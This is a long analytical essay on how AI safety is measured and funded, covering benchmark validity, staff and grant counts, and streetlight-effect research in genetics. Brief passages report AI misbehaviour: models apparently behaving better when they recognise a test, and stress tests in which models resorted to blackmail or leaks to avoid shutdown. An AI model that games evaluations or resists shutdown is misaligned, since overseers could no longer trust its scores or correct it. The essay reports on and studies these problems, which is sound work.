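Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and sexual requests made up 5.93%. The formula gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, a far larger difference than the refusal rates show. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its formula gives about 900.) The estimate still omits severity, and one answer that encourages suicide may be worse than 900 sexual ones. It also uses the habits of ordinary users, which don't indicate how often someone will try to make a weapon.

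### Models that recognise a test

A test with a clear definition and sound statistics can still give a misleading score if a model behaves better when it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of situations unless it recognises a test, in which case it always behaves well. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%. If its successor is otherwise the same but recognises 99%, they will measure 0.08%, a tenfold improvement in the score that makes users no safer. More capable models would probably recognise more tests, so a correlation between benchmark scores and capability might raise suspicion, but it couldn't show whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

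*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a philosopher of AI, raises a related problem. Many tests describe a situation and ask a language model what it would do. The answer may be a poor prediction of what an AI agent would do in that situation, because the agent would receive different information and could take different actions. The talk's abstract gives an argument but no measurements. The low agreement between R-Judge, where models judge, and AgentHarm, where they act, is consistent with that argument.

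Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens to people. Language models had outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, raising fears that they would help amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They registered their analysis plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

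This is much closer to an outcome measure than any benchmark score, and it suggests that the benchmarks overstated how much the models would help a beginner. But a trial of this size can miss a large effect. If 10% of people succeeded without AI and 20% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. The result also applies to models from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. A developer can run a benchmark on the day it finishes a model, whereas recruiting and training 153 people takes months. Such trials may be most useful for finding out which of the quicker tests predict their results.

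### Risks without a test

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks with the list of capabilities and tendencies that developers should assess under the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. They used a language model to match 194,955 benchmark questions to the list, after checking its judgement against expert labels for 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Five questions in total concerned autonomy, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

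The zeros are less alarming than they sound. The questions come from six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge or reasoning, so it isn't surprising that none of them cover self-replication. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a specialised biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Counting questions is also a crude measure of coverage, since one realistic simulation in which a model could disable its monitoring would be more useful than thousands of multiple-choice questions. But the study supports its narrower conclusion that a developer can't comply with the Code by reporting the usual public benchmarks.

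Yu and colleagues' review is better evidence of a gap, because all 210 benchmarks it covers are meant for safety. They classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks in predefined ways. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that people already expect, and just two are designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 34% include a statement of which risks they leave out. Some imbalance is unavoidable, since nobody can write a fixed test for a danger they haven't imagined. Open-ended red teaming is better suited to finding such dangers, although its results are harder to compare.

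*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It graded each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on each subject, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out.

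Their ten interviews with developers offer some direct evidence that ease of measurement affects what people work on. One developer said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, got more attention because people knew how to measure it, and called the other subjects "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". But someone else attributed the pattern to companies' fear for their reputations.

Environmental reporting also shows that companies don't always disclose what is easy to measure. They know how much hardware they use, and their reports once included details like this. But the average grade for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. These numbers are missing because of incentives, and a better metric wouldn't get companies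 to report them again.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some widely recognized risks are badly suited to the tests that companies use. Under their safety frameworks, companies test each model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when it crosses a threshold. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh argues that this definition excludes harm from many models together and harm to which AI only contributes.

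Judging models one at a time can miss the risk they pose together. Suppose a company may release any model with less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 20 models each have an independent 0.8% chance, all of them pass, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%.

Slow harms are even harder to measure. Automation might spread through the economy until society depends on systems it can't control, or AI-written misinformation might gradually erode trust in elections. This could happen without any single model doing anything that looks catastrophic, and there may be no clear point at which the danger becomes serious. Testing one model before release can't detect a trend in society, even if the test has high construct validity.

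Kasirzadeh also objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for its figures. A company could escape stricter rules by arguing for a higher death threshold. Choosing the threshold involves judgements about the value of life and about who has the authority to decide, which better testing can't settle. Kasirzadeh would have international groups of experts and policymakers do the institutional work of justifying the threshold.

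Monitoring models after release should be better at catching slow or combined harms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on it in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), divides monitoring into six kinds, which track whether a system works as intended, how dependable its service is, how people interact with it, how secure it is, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Rao and colleagues found that organisations don't share enough information about incidents, and that people disagree about who should do the monitoring and how often. But to keep the task manageable, they mostly left out measures of society and the wider economy, where Kasirzadeh's slow harms would appear.

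### Which repairs would help

Ren and colleagues propose reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and looking for safety properties that don't simply improve with scale. This would make safetywashing harder, but it wouldn't help someone drafting an incident-reporting law, and it could make the competition for funding more uneven. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a less noisy score can justify a larger bonus, which draws effort away from unmeasured work. That shift would be worthwhile if the benchmark tracked a serious risk, but a benchmark can be accurate without doing so.

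Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several metrics that constrain one another. In automated hiring, an organisation might check accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability when the applicants change. For AI models, a developer could measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on one of these measures tend to do badly on the other, so a developer can't easily improve both by making a model more cautious. But with more scores, a company also has more chances to pick a flattering one to advertise. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the set of scores in advance.

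Using several metrics could also help institutional work, since no single number measures the full effect of a law. A funder could look at how many incidents companies report, how quickly they respond and how often the same failure recurs. These figures would need interpretation, because a rise in reports might mean more accidents or better compliance.

The same article recommends a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that each expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure. Warning signs would include a sudden increase in near-perfect scores and benchmark gains without matching improvement in use. The article is more pessimistic about fixed tests than Ren and colleagues are. It predicts that every metric will decay as developers optimise for it, in line with Goodhart's law, and recommends that overseers study how metrics decay as well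 as replace them. However, expiry dates have drawbacks: they make long-term comparisons harder, and a company might campaign to retire a test that its models keep failing.

Someone would also have to do the reviews, preferably people whose income doesn't depend on the result. Sunset clauses would therefore require institutional work even if they were meant only to keep technical scores trustworthy. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a comparable procedure for medical devices that use AI. The company submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make to the system and how it will check each one.

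For epistemic work, the easiest fix may be Yu and colleagues' proposal that every benchmark come with a statement of the risks it leaves out. An official who reads a safety report would then know what a good score doesn't cover. These statements could also make some hidden problems visible, as Dai recommends, before anyone knows how to measure them.

Monitoring and incident reporting would help institutional work most, because they could supply the outcome data it lacks. Technical researchers could also use the data to check whether a benchmark had predicted what went wrong. But companies may not collect or publish the data voluntarily. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us."

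## Where the money, people and papers go

Better benchmarks would help funders who choose projects by benchmark scores, but it isn't clear that many do. It is also unclear how far money and people favour technical work, because nobody keeps accounts for AI safety as a whole. The available counts come from volunteers and researchers who disagree about what to include, and sometimes about whether a particular organisation does technical work.

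### People

The fullest count of staff is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many full-time equivalents each had working on AI safety. The total was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. Every organisation on the list has a label for its type of work, and adding up the staff under each label gives this division:

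| Type of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Alignment theory | 12 |
| Other or mixed technical work | 288 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting and other non-technical work | 26 |

Technical work has 55% of the staff, a smaller majority than the critics' complaints might suggest. McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so the non-technical share appears to have risen from 25% to about 45% in three years, while safety benchmarks multiplied. Some of that rise may come from a more thorough search, but if metrics were driving people out of institutional work, other factors more than offset the effect.

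The division within technical work looks more like the one Wentworth complains about. Only 12 of 604 people work on alignment theory, compared with 222 on interpretability and evaluations. MIRI had about ten more theorists until it gave up technical research for policy and communications in 2024.

These numbers are rough. McAleese agreed with a commenter that the list counts people at organisations known for AI safety, and so misses many academics. The commenter also suggested looking at Chinese institutes and at American centres for "responsible AI". Another commenter noticed that McAleese always revised past years' figures upward, and inferred that the current figures might be 50% to 100% too low. Some entries are probably too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

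The list is especially doubtful for AI companies. It counts 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, including 30 at DeepMind, where a commenter believed there were more than 40. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if McAleese missed half of the companies' safety staff, Olson is right that they are few.

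### Money

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures combine all three categories, so they don't show how much went to research and can't be compared with what Coefficient Giving spends on policy.

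The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the online donation platform Manifund, covers thirteen funders. Its estimates add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Public grant lists would be a poor substitute for these estimates because they can omit large grants. For example, Coefficient Giving's own database doesn't include its $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution, announced in July.

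The bulletin doesn't divide spending by type of work, but it describes what each funder wants. Several want to fund institutional work. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to give about $100 million in 2026, concentrates on international cooperation and on governance and safety capacity in Asia and Europe. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), lists liability laws, speed limits on AI and certification of data centres among his priorities. Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic research and is much smaller, at about $20 million.

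Breakdowns of actual grants tend to divide money by cause, not by the type of work within AI safety. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* assigns 86% of SFF's $34 million to AI and counts biosecurity separately, but the AI figure doesn't show how much went to engineers and how much to lawyers.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* tries to divide the money by research direction, using 79 grants and programme budgets from 2005 to mid-2026, worth $764 million in all. Field-building received $326 million, evaluations about $97 million and interpretability about $1 million. These totals depend heavily on how the money is labelled. The field-building total includes the UK government's AI safety taskforce, and about two thirds of the evaluations money consists of the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU. One of these bodies, the EU AI Office, helps enforce the AI Act, and McAleese counts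 its staff as governance.

A few large grants can also change the apparent trend in funding. The dataset's author reports that governance funding rose about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The yearly figures given for that rise omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $55 million over five years to a policy institute at Georgetown University. Measured from 2019 instead, funding could appear to have fallen.

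The same author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but much of the $339 million counted as government money is multi-year budgets that had been announced and not necessarily spent. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than $339 million in 2025, according to figures it released after the author had finished collecting data. Government programmes still affect the balance between types of work. For example, AI Forge, run by two US research agencies, pays universities about $1.5 million per project for technical work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

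### Papers

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts papers by searching titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for safety-related phrases, counting each match once. The total rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Part of that growth is a change in vocabulary, since more people now describe their work as safety. The search measures institutional work poorly because policy memos and draft laws seldom appear on arXiv.

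The author also compared each topic's papers with its grants:

gap = papers on the topic / (papers per dollar across the field × dollars granted to the topic)

A gap of 1 means the topic has as many papers as its funding would predict. Interpretability has a gap of about 37. Governance and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents) both have gaps below 1.

The gap between funding and paper counts is too unreliable to support or undermine the claim that funders chase papers. Funders gave theory and governance more than the number of papers would predict, and interpretability far less, which at face value counts against the claim. But the calculation leaves out most of the money behind interpretability, because AI companies and universities pay the salaries of the people who write the papers. The dataset also lists the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability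 company, separately from grants. Governance and theory may look unproductive partly because the search misses their papers.

Company research is easier to measure. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv titles, then gave each paper one category based on its title and abstract. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The remaining 11 were spread across five other categories. No papers were categorized under safety in interactions among several AI systems or under control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it tries to.

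Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out governance research, so their figures don't show how companies treat it. They also missed unpublished work and some of DeepMind's research on multiple AI systems, because the titles didn't contain their search terms. They offer an explanation of the pattern that doesn't depend on metrics. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on this test because it makes chatbots more helpful.

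They predicted that companies would be slow to take up three areas: safety among multiple AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. They made an exception for Anthropic in the last area because it had pioneered such work. In 2025 Anthropic published its test with a hidden-goal model, and then stress tests in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably not have published these results. In 2026 DeepMind joined other funders in offering outside researchers up to $10 million for work on safety among multiple AI systems.

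### What funders and programmes look for

MATS uses papers and citations to advertise its success, but it admits empirical researchers using a formula that scores their skills. Funders mention papers even less. Coefficient Giving's published criteria for AI governance grants include a project's theory of how it will bring about change, the applicant's track record and judgement, awareness of risks, and cost-effectiveness. It weighs these "holistically", without assigning fixed points to each. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects in law, policy, international coordination and technical governance, and was open to people outside universities.

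Other funders use numbers to predict results or score applications, rather than to count output. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says its grant recommendations include quantitative predictions of the results. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly made small grants, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded it if the average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. Managers had no guidance on what deserved a particular score, so the scores recorded their opinions, and a manager could be impressed by a long publication list or ignore it.

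Some newer funders ask for very little evidence of past work. The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and accepts applicants at any career stage. The small-grant application at BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, takes about 15 minutes. By contrast, a fund from the data company Mercor pays only institutions, which excludes researchers working alone.

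Metrics mostly affect grant decisions through "track record". A grantmaker can check the record of an applicant with five papers in minutes. An applicant who spent the same time talking to legislators may have a better record, but the grantmaker would have to call the legislators to check it.

### The critics' counts

Critics cite a figure that implementation work, such as drafting safety laws and getting officials to adopt them, receives less than 10% as much funding as research. The figure comes from the summary of Michael Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*. The think tank Rethink Priorities, which commissioned the report, prepared the summary and attributes the figure to "quick estimates". In the body of the report, Dickens says that research seems to get much more money than policy and advocacy, but admits making no serious attempt to measure the difference.

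A rough check against McAleese's list suggests the estimate is plausible for advocacy. The list's 79 advocates amount to about 10% of the 765 people in technical work and non-technical research. But implementation is broader than advocacy, and adding the 85 staff that McAleese counts as doing governance work at the EU AI Office and the British and American government institutes raises the figure to 21%. A donor deciding whether to fund advocacy should probably use the lower number, because governments pay their own officials. However, that number would understate how much effort goes into putting safety rules into practice.

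Another critic, who had run an advocacy group until it ran out of money, looked at who makes the grants. Using LinkedIn and staff biographies, the critic classified people working on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures in mid-2025. One person was clearly an experienced political advocate, five were borderline and ten had minor political experience. Fifteen had mainly done academic-style research, as had three of the ten with minor political experience. The critic counted borderline people as half an advocate and half a researcher, and gave smaller weights for minor experience:

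advocates = 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.15 = 5

researchers = 15 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 19

That gives the claimed ratio of almost four academic-style thinkers to every advocate. Counting the five borderline people entirely as advocates would lower the ratio to 2.2, while counting only the clear cases would raise it to 15. Some of the borderline entries were jobs that Longview hadn't filled yet, and the "researchers" included recent graduates. Still, no reasonable choice of weights makes advocates the majority.

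The critic links this ratio to an estimate that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and suspects that grantmakers fund people like themselves. That may be true, but the two ratios would also match if the funders and the organisations they support hired from the same pool of researchers.

Funders saw drafts of these criticisms and, by the critic's account, corrected some facts without explaining why research was the better investment. One grantmaker worried that explicit targets would lead advocacy groups to schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at LTFF had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Another LTFF manager doubted that any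 well-functioning fund had formal criteria, though the critic easily found foundations that do.

Open Philanthropy praised the policy ideas of the group it had turned down, but doubted the group's political skill and said that other organisations were now doing good advocacy. Its letter included no scores, and the critic never learned how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills a funder would have expected for $2 million.

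The critic is right that funders' refusal to set numerical targets for advocacy makes their decisions hard to check or learn from. But it also means they aren't rejecting advocacy for missing such targets, which weakens the case for blaming metrics.

### Other explanations for the split

If grantmakers' backgrounds are the cause, a funder that hires political staff should start making more advocacy grants even if it changes nothing else. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for a policy specialist soon after. Comparing their grants before and after would help test this, but both organisations also had much more money to give by 2026, which would have changed their grants anyway.

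The supply of applicants could produce a similar split even if funders had no bias. Training programmes turn out mainly researchers, and by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field in 2025. If 80% of applicants are technical and a funder accepts a tenth of each kind, 80% of its grants will be technical. Detecting a preference therefore requires data on rejected applicants. Most funders keep that data private, but Manifund makes proposals public, so someone could compare success rates there now. The critic doubts that supply is the problem for advocacy, because Washington in mid-2025 was full of experienced people who had lost government jobs.

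Tax law is a better explanation for lobbying in particular. US charities can do only a limited amount of it, and gifts to the kind of non-profit that can lobby freely aren't tax-deductible. Open Philanthropy said in its letter that this made money for such groups scarce and its own standard for funding them especially high. LTFF's managers cited difficulties with policy-related grants as part of the reason it closed in August 2026. But the law doesn't stop a charity from teaching officials about AI risk, so a shortage of that work would need a different explanation. If tax law is the cause, advocacy should be better funded in countries with looser rules, but nobody seems to have checked.

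Company incentives have only a small effect on McAleese's totals. Without the staff of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, technical work would make up 52% of the field instead of 55%. But companies also donate their products, and computing power is more useful to technical researchers than to policy institutes. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

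Finally, funders may have concluded that technical work is worth more than advocacy. Dickens reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because advocacy is more neglected and seems somewhat more likely to succeed. Funders who believed in technical work for its own sake should be willing to fund the kind that produces no scores, but few seem willing, since only 12 people work in alignment theory. They may, however, agree with Kwa that much of the theory has stalled. Researchers could test these explanations by asking grantmakers, before they decide, how much each project would reduce risk if it worked and how likely it is to work. If projects with more countable output still won more often after accounting for those answers, legibility itself would be influencing funding decisions.

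A cleaner test would hide applicants' publication lists from a random half of the evaluators, but no AI safety funder appears to have tried it. In one accidental experiment in 2026, LTFF's unfinished applications went to Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a different method, so some of the same applicants will have faced two sets of judges. According to Manifund, the new fund expected to give about $45 million in its first round but had published no list of grants by 1 November. Even this comparison won't isolate the effect of metrics, because the fund's evaluators include Nate Soares, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Richard Ngo, who have all criticised the field's choice of problems. A shift toward theory might only reflect the new evaluators' preferences.

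SFF's 2026 funding is little help here because too much changed at once. SFF divided its main round into three tracks, and a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, joined Tallinn. The Freedom track received $31 million instead of the planned $2–4 million, which does show how far donors and evaluators can depart from a plan.

### Who will get the new money

According to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people are available to advise them. The post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has reason to stress the shortage. By the post's estimate, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

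A grantmaker who has to give away $30 million in 2,000 working hours must average $15,000 an hour. A $100,000 proposal would get less than seven hours of attention, including any time spent talking to the applicant. If the grantmaker had to give away $100 million, the same proposal would get two hours. A grantmaker that busy can make fewer, larger grants, or rely on signs of quality that are quick to check, such as papers, a well-known employer or a friend's recommendation.

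Some people in the effective altruism movement therefore expect the new money to go mostly to applicants who already have these things. They worry about people in Lagos or Jakarta who draft governance frameworks without pay, and whose work is public but carries no credential that a funder recognises. They also expect organisations to start choosing projects for their appeal to funders. This is a forecast, not a finding, but it follows from the shortage of grantmakers. It also doesn't depend on anyone preferring technical work, since a famous law professor would benefit as much as a famous computer scientist.

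Coefficient Giving's biggest recent commitments partly fit the forecast. Besides the grant to Resolution, they include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established technical group, and $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, perhaps the most legible credential in mathematics. In September Coefficient Giving began inviting founders to propose new organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which could bring in people it doesn't already know.

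Newcomers are getting grants too, but small ones. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year, totalling $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. The Resolution grant was 17 times that total. BlueDot has also taken over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers, and it offers the founders it backs introductions to Coefficient Giving and Longview. Its records could therefore help test the selection model.

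## What other sciences show about steering research by measures

Nobody can yet say which AI safety projects reduced risk, so we can't tell from the field's own record whether measures have steered researchers well. But geneticists eventually learn which of their early leads were good, and economists have used that knowledge to study how early results affect a search.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that accurate information can slow discovery even when everyone reasons perfectly well. Their claim is stronger than the point of the joke about the drunk, and they support it with a mathematical model, an experiment and forty years of research on genetic disease.

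### One good project among five

Suppose five people each choose one of five projects. Each project independently has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. The people choose in turn, seeing earlier picks but not their values. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried, and then they all choose once more. In each round, a person earns the full value of the project they pick, even if others pick it too.

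An untried project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look alike, so people lose nothing by spreading out and trying all five. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second round everyone moves to the best project found.

If everyone is told at the start that one particular project is worth 6, a person who tries something else gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on average in the first round. In return, they have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which is 9 more than the known one and would give them an average gain of 1.8 in the second round. Because the average gain is smaller than the loss, all five people choose the known project in both rounds and never find out what the others were worth.

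| What everyone knows at the start | Group's expected earnings | Chance of finding a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 67 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 60 | 0% |
| One project is worth 15 | 150 | 100% |

The cause is free-riding. A person who explores bears the whole cost of 2.4, but a discovery would be worth an average of 1.8 to each of the five people, or 9 in total, so each would prefer that someone else explore. A coordinator who sent four people to untried projects and one to the known project would raise the group's expected earnings from 60 to 77.

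Information does harm in this model only under fairly narrow conditions. If the other numbers stay the same, the middling value has to be between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range people explore anyway, and above it the known project is good enough that the group gains from hearing about it. News of the best project always helps, and news of a worthless one sends people elsewhere. The harm also shrinks if latecomers to a project earn less.

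### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment in December 2024. They had 180 participants, mostly students, recruited through the University of Vienna. Following the model's rules, groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% likely), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Each person played 20 rounds. In some rounds the players began with no information, and in others they could see what one mountain contained.

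The main comparison covers 480 rounds in which players could share a gem without loss. When there was a diamond, groups with no information always found it, while groups that had seen a ruby found the diamond in only 46% of rounds. The groups that had seen a ruby explored 45% of the unknown mountains, compared with 83% for groups with no information, and earned 68% of the possible maximum, compared with 73%. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

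Groups that saw a ruby earned about €4.80 more than groups with no information in the first period, but about €8.00 less in the second. A funder who reviewed them after the first period would have concluded that the information was useful.

Some players explored when, under the model, they shouldn't have, and players who disliked risk explored less. Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, reran the game with agents built on GPT-4 and got a similar result. A few agents with different attitudes to risk or to the group's welfare were enough to weaken the effect. Simulated players are poor evidence about people, as Tranchero and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that a field may not need many people who persist in exploring.

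Competition also reduced the harm from seeing a ruby. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, seeing a ruby cut the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points instead of 56, though the smaller estimate is statistically uncertain. When only the first player earned anything, the effect disappeared, which was nearly inevitable with five players and five mountains.

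The model assumes that a project's value gives no information about the value of similar projects, which limits how far the result applies. *Space Exploration* (Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov, 2026) reports an experiment in which similar options did have similar values, and people largely adjusted their search to take advantage of this. If good ideas cluster, people can use a middling result to decide where to look next.

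### Middling genes

Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL, the "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the disease and a gene called APOA1, and researchers followed that lead for years. They didn't identify the real cause, a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. The early leads for Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, were weak, and researchers searched more widely. They found its gene in 1991, eight years earlier, though the two diseases had received similar numbers of publications.

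To see whether this pattern holds generally, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called the top 10% of links strong, the next 30% middling and the rest weak. They sorted 5,519 diseases by the best link found before 2000 and looked at what happened afterwards.

In their abstract, they report that diseases with a middling early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough (a strong link) than diseases with only weak leads. For the full sample, the estimate is 10.5 points, with a delay of 1.7 years. It is close to 16 points only for the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers. Using the database's scores from 2015 instead of 2020 reduces the estimate to about 5 points, which chance could more plausibly explain.

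Early leads aren't random, so diseases with middling leads might differ from others in some way that also makes them harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects the early lead and, they assume, affects the eventual breakthrough only through that lead. Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, and scientists tend to study those first because experiments on mice are cheaper. For each disease, the instrument is the share of genes with a mouse counterpart that have middling links. That share was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

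By this method, a middling lead lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 16 years. There are three reasons to doubt these figures. The comparison group now includes diseases with a strong early link, where the breakthrough had already happened. A disease with many middling genes may also have fewer strong ones to find. Finally, up to 0.2 of a possible 1 in the score comes from evidence from rodents and up to 0.1 from the number of publications, so the score partly measures how much attention a gene has had.

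Following each disease over time gives better evidence. After the first middling discovery, the number of new genes that researchers explored per paper fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Some of this decline may have been sensible, since a promising lead deserves follow-up. But delays were longer even among diseases for which researchers eventually found a strong gene, so a lack of better genes to find can't fully explain them.

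The genetics data provide less evidence about competition than the experiment does. Among diseases with the fewest researchers, a middling lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. Among diseases with the most researchers, the estimated reduction was 4.4 points, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could easily be as large as in the first group. The estimated delays were nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

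### Why scientists study so few genes

Scientists also concentrate on a small share of genes for reasons that have little to do with how they are scored. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers had been published on each human gene. Using 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much protein it makes, they got a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual rankings. Just 15 features did almost as well. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

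Many of those features make a gene easier to study with older methods, and scientists kept studying the genes they chose early. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The same approach predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a correlation of 0.70, and adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73. Scientists favour important genes, but by much more than the genes' importance seems to justify.

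Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", meaning data that cover the whole search space, and give the Human Genome Project as an example. But Stoeger and colleagues found that the project had, with rare exceptions, failed to get scientists to explore new genes, and that inequality in the attention genes receive had stayed constant since 2000.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that one point where scientists drop unfamiliar genes is when they write up their results. In 148 studies that measured activity across the whole genome, 18,295 genes showed a change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, mostly genes that were already well studied.

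Papers on less-studied genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001, though Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference either way for genome-wide studies. Scientists still avoided these genes, so fear of a poor citation count doesn't seem to be the reason. Habit and the availability of laboratory materials may matter more, in which case abolishing citation counts wouldn't do much to spread attention to more genes.

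### Paying for papers and tolerating failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all the money into the third project and later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

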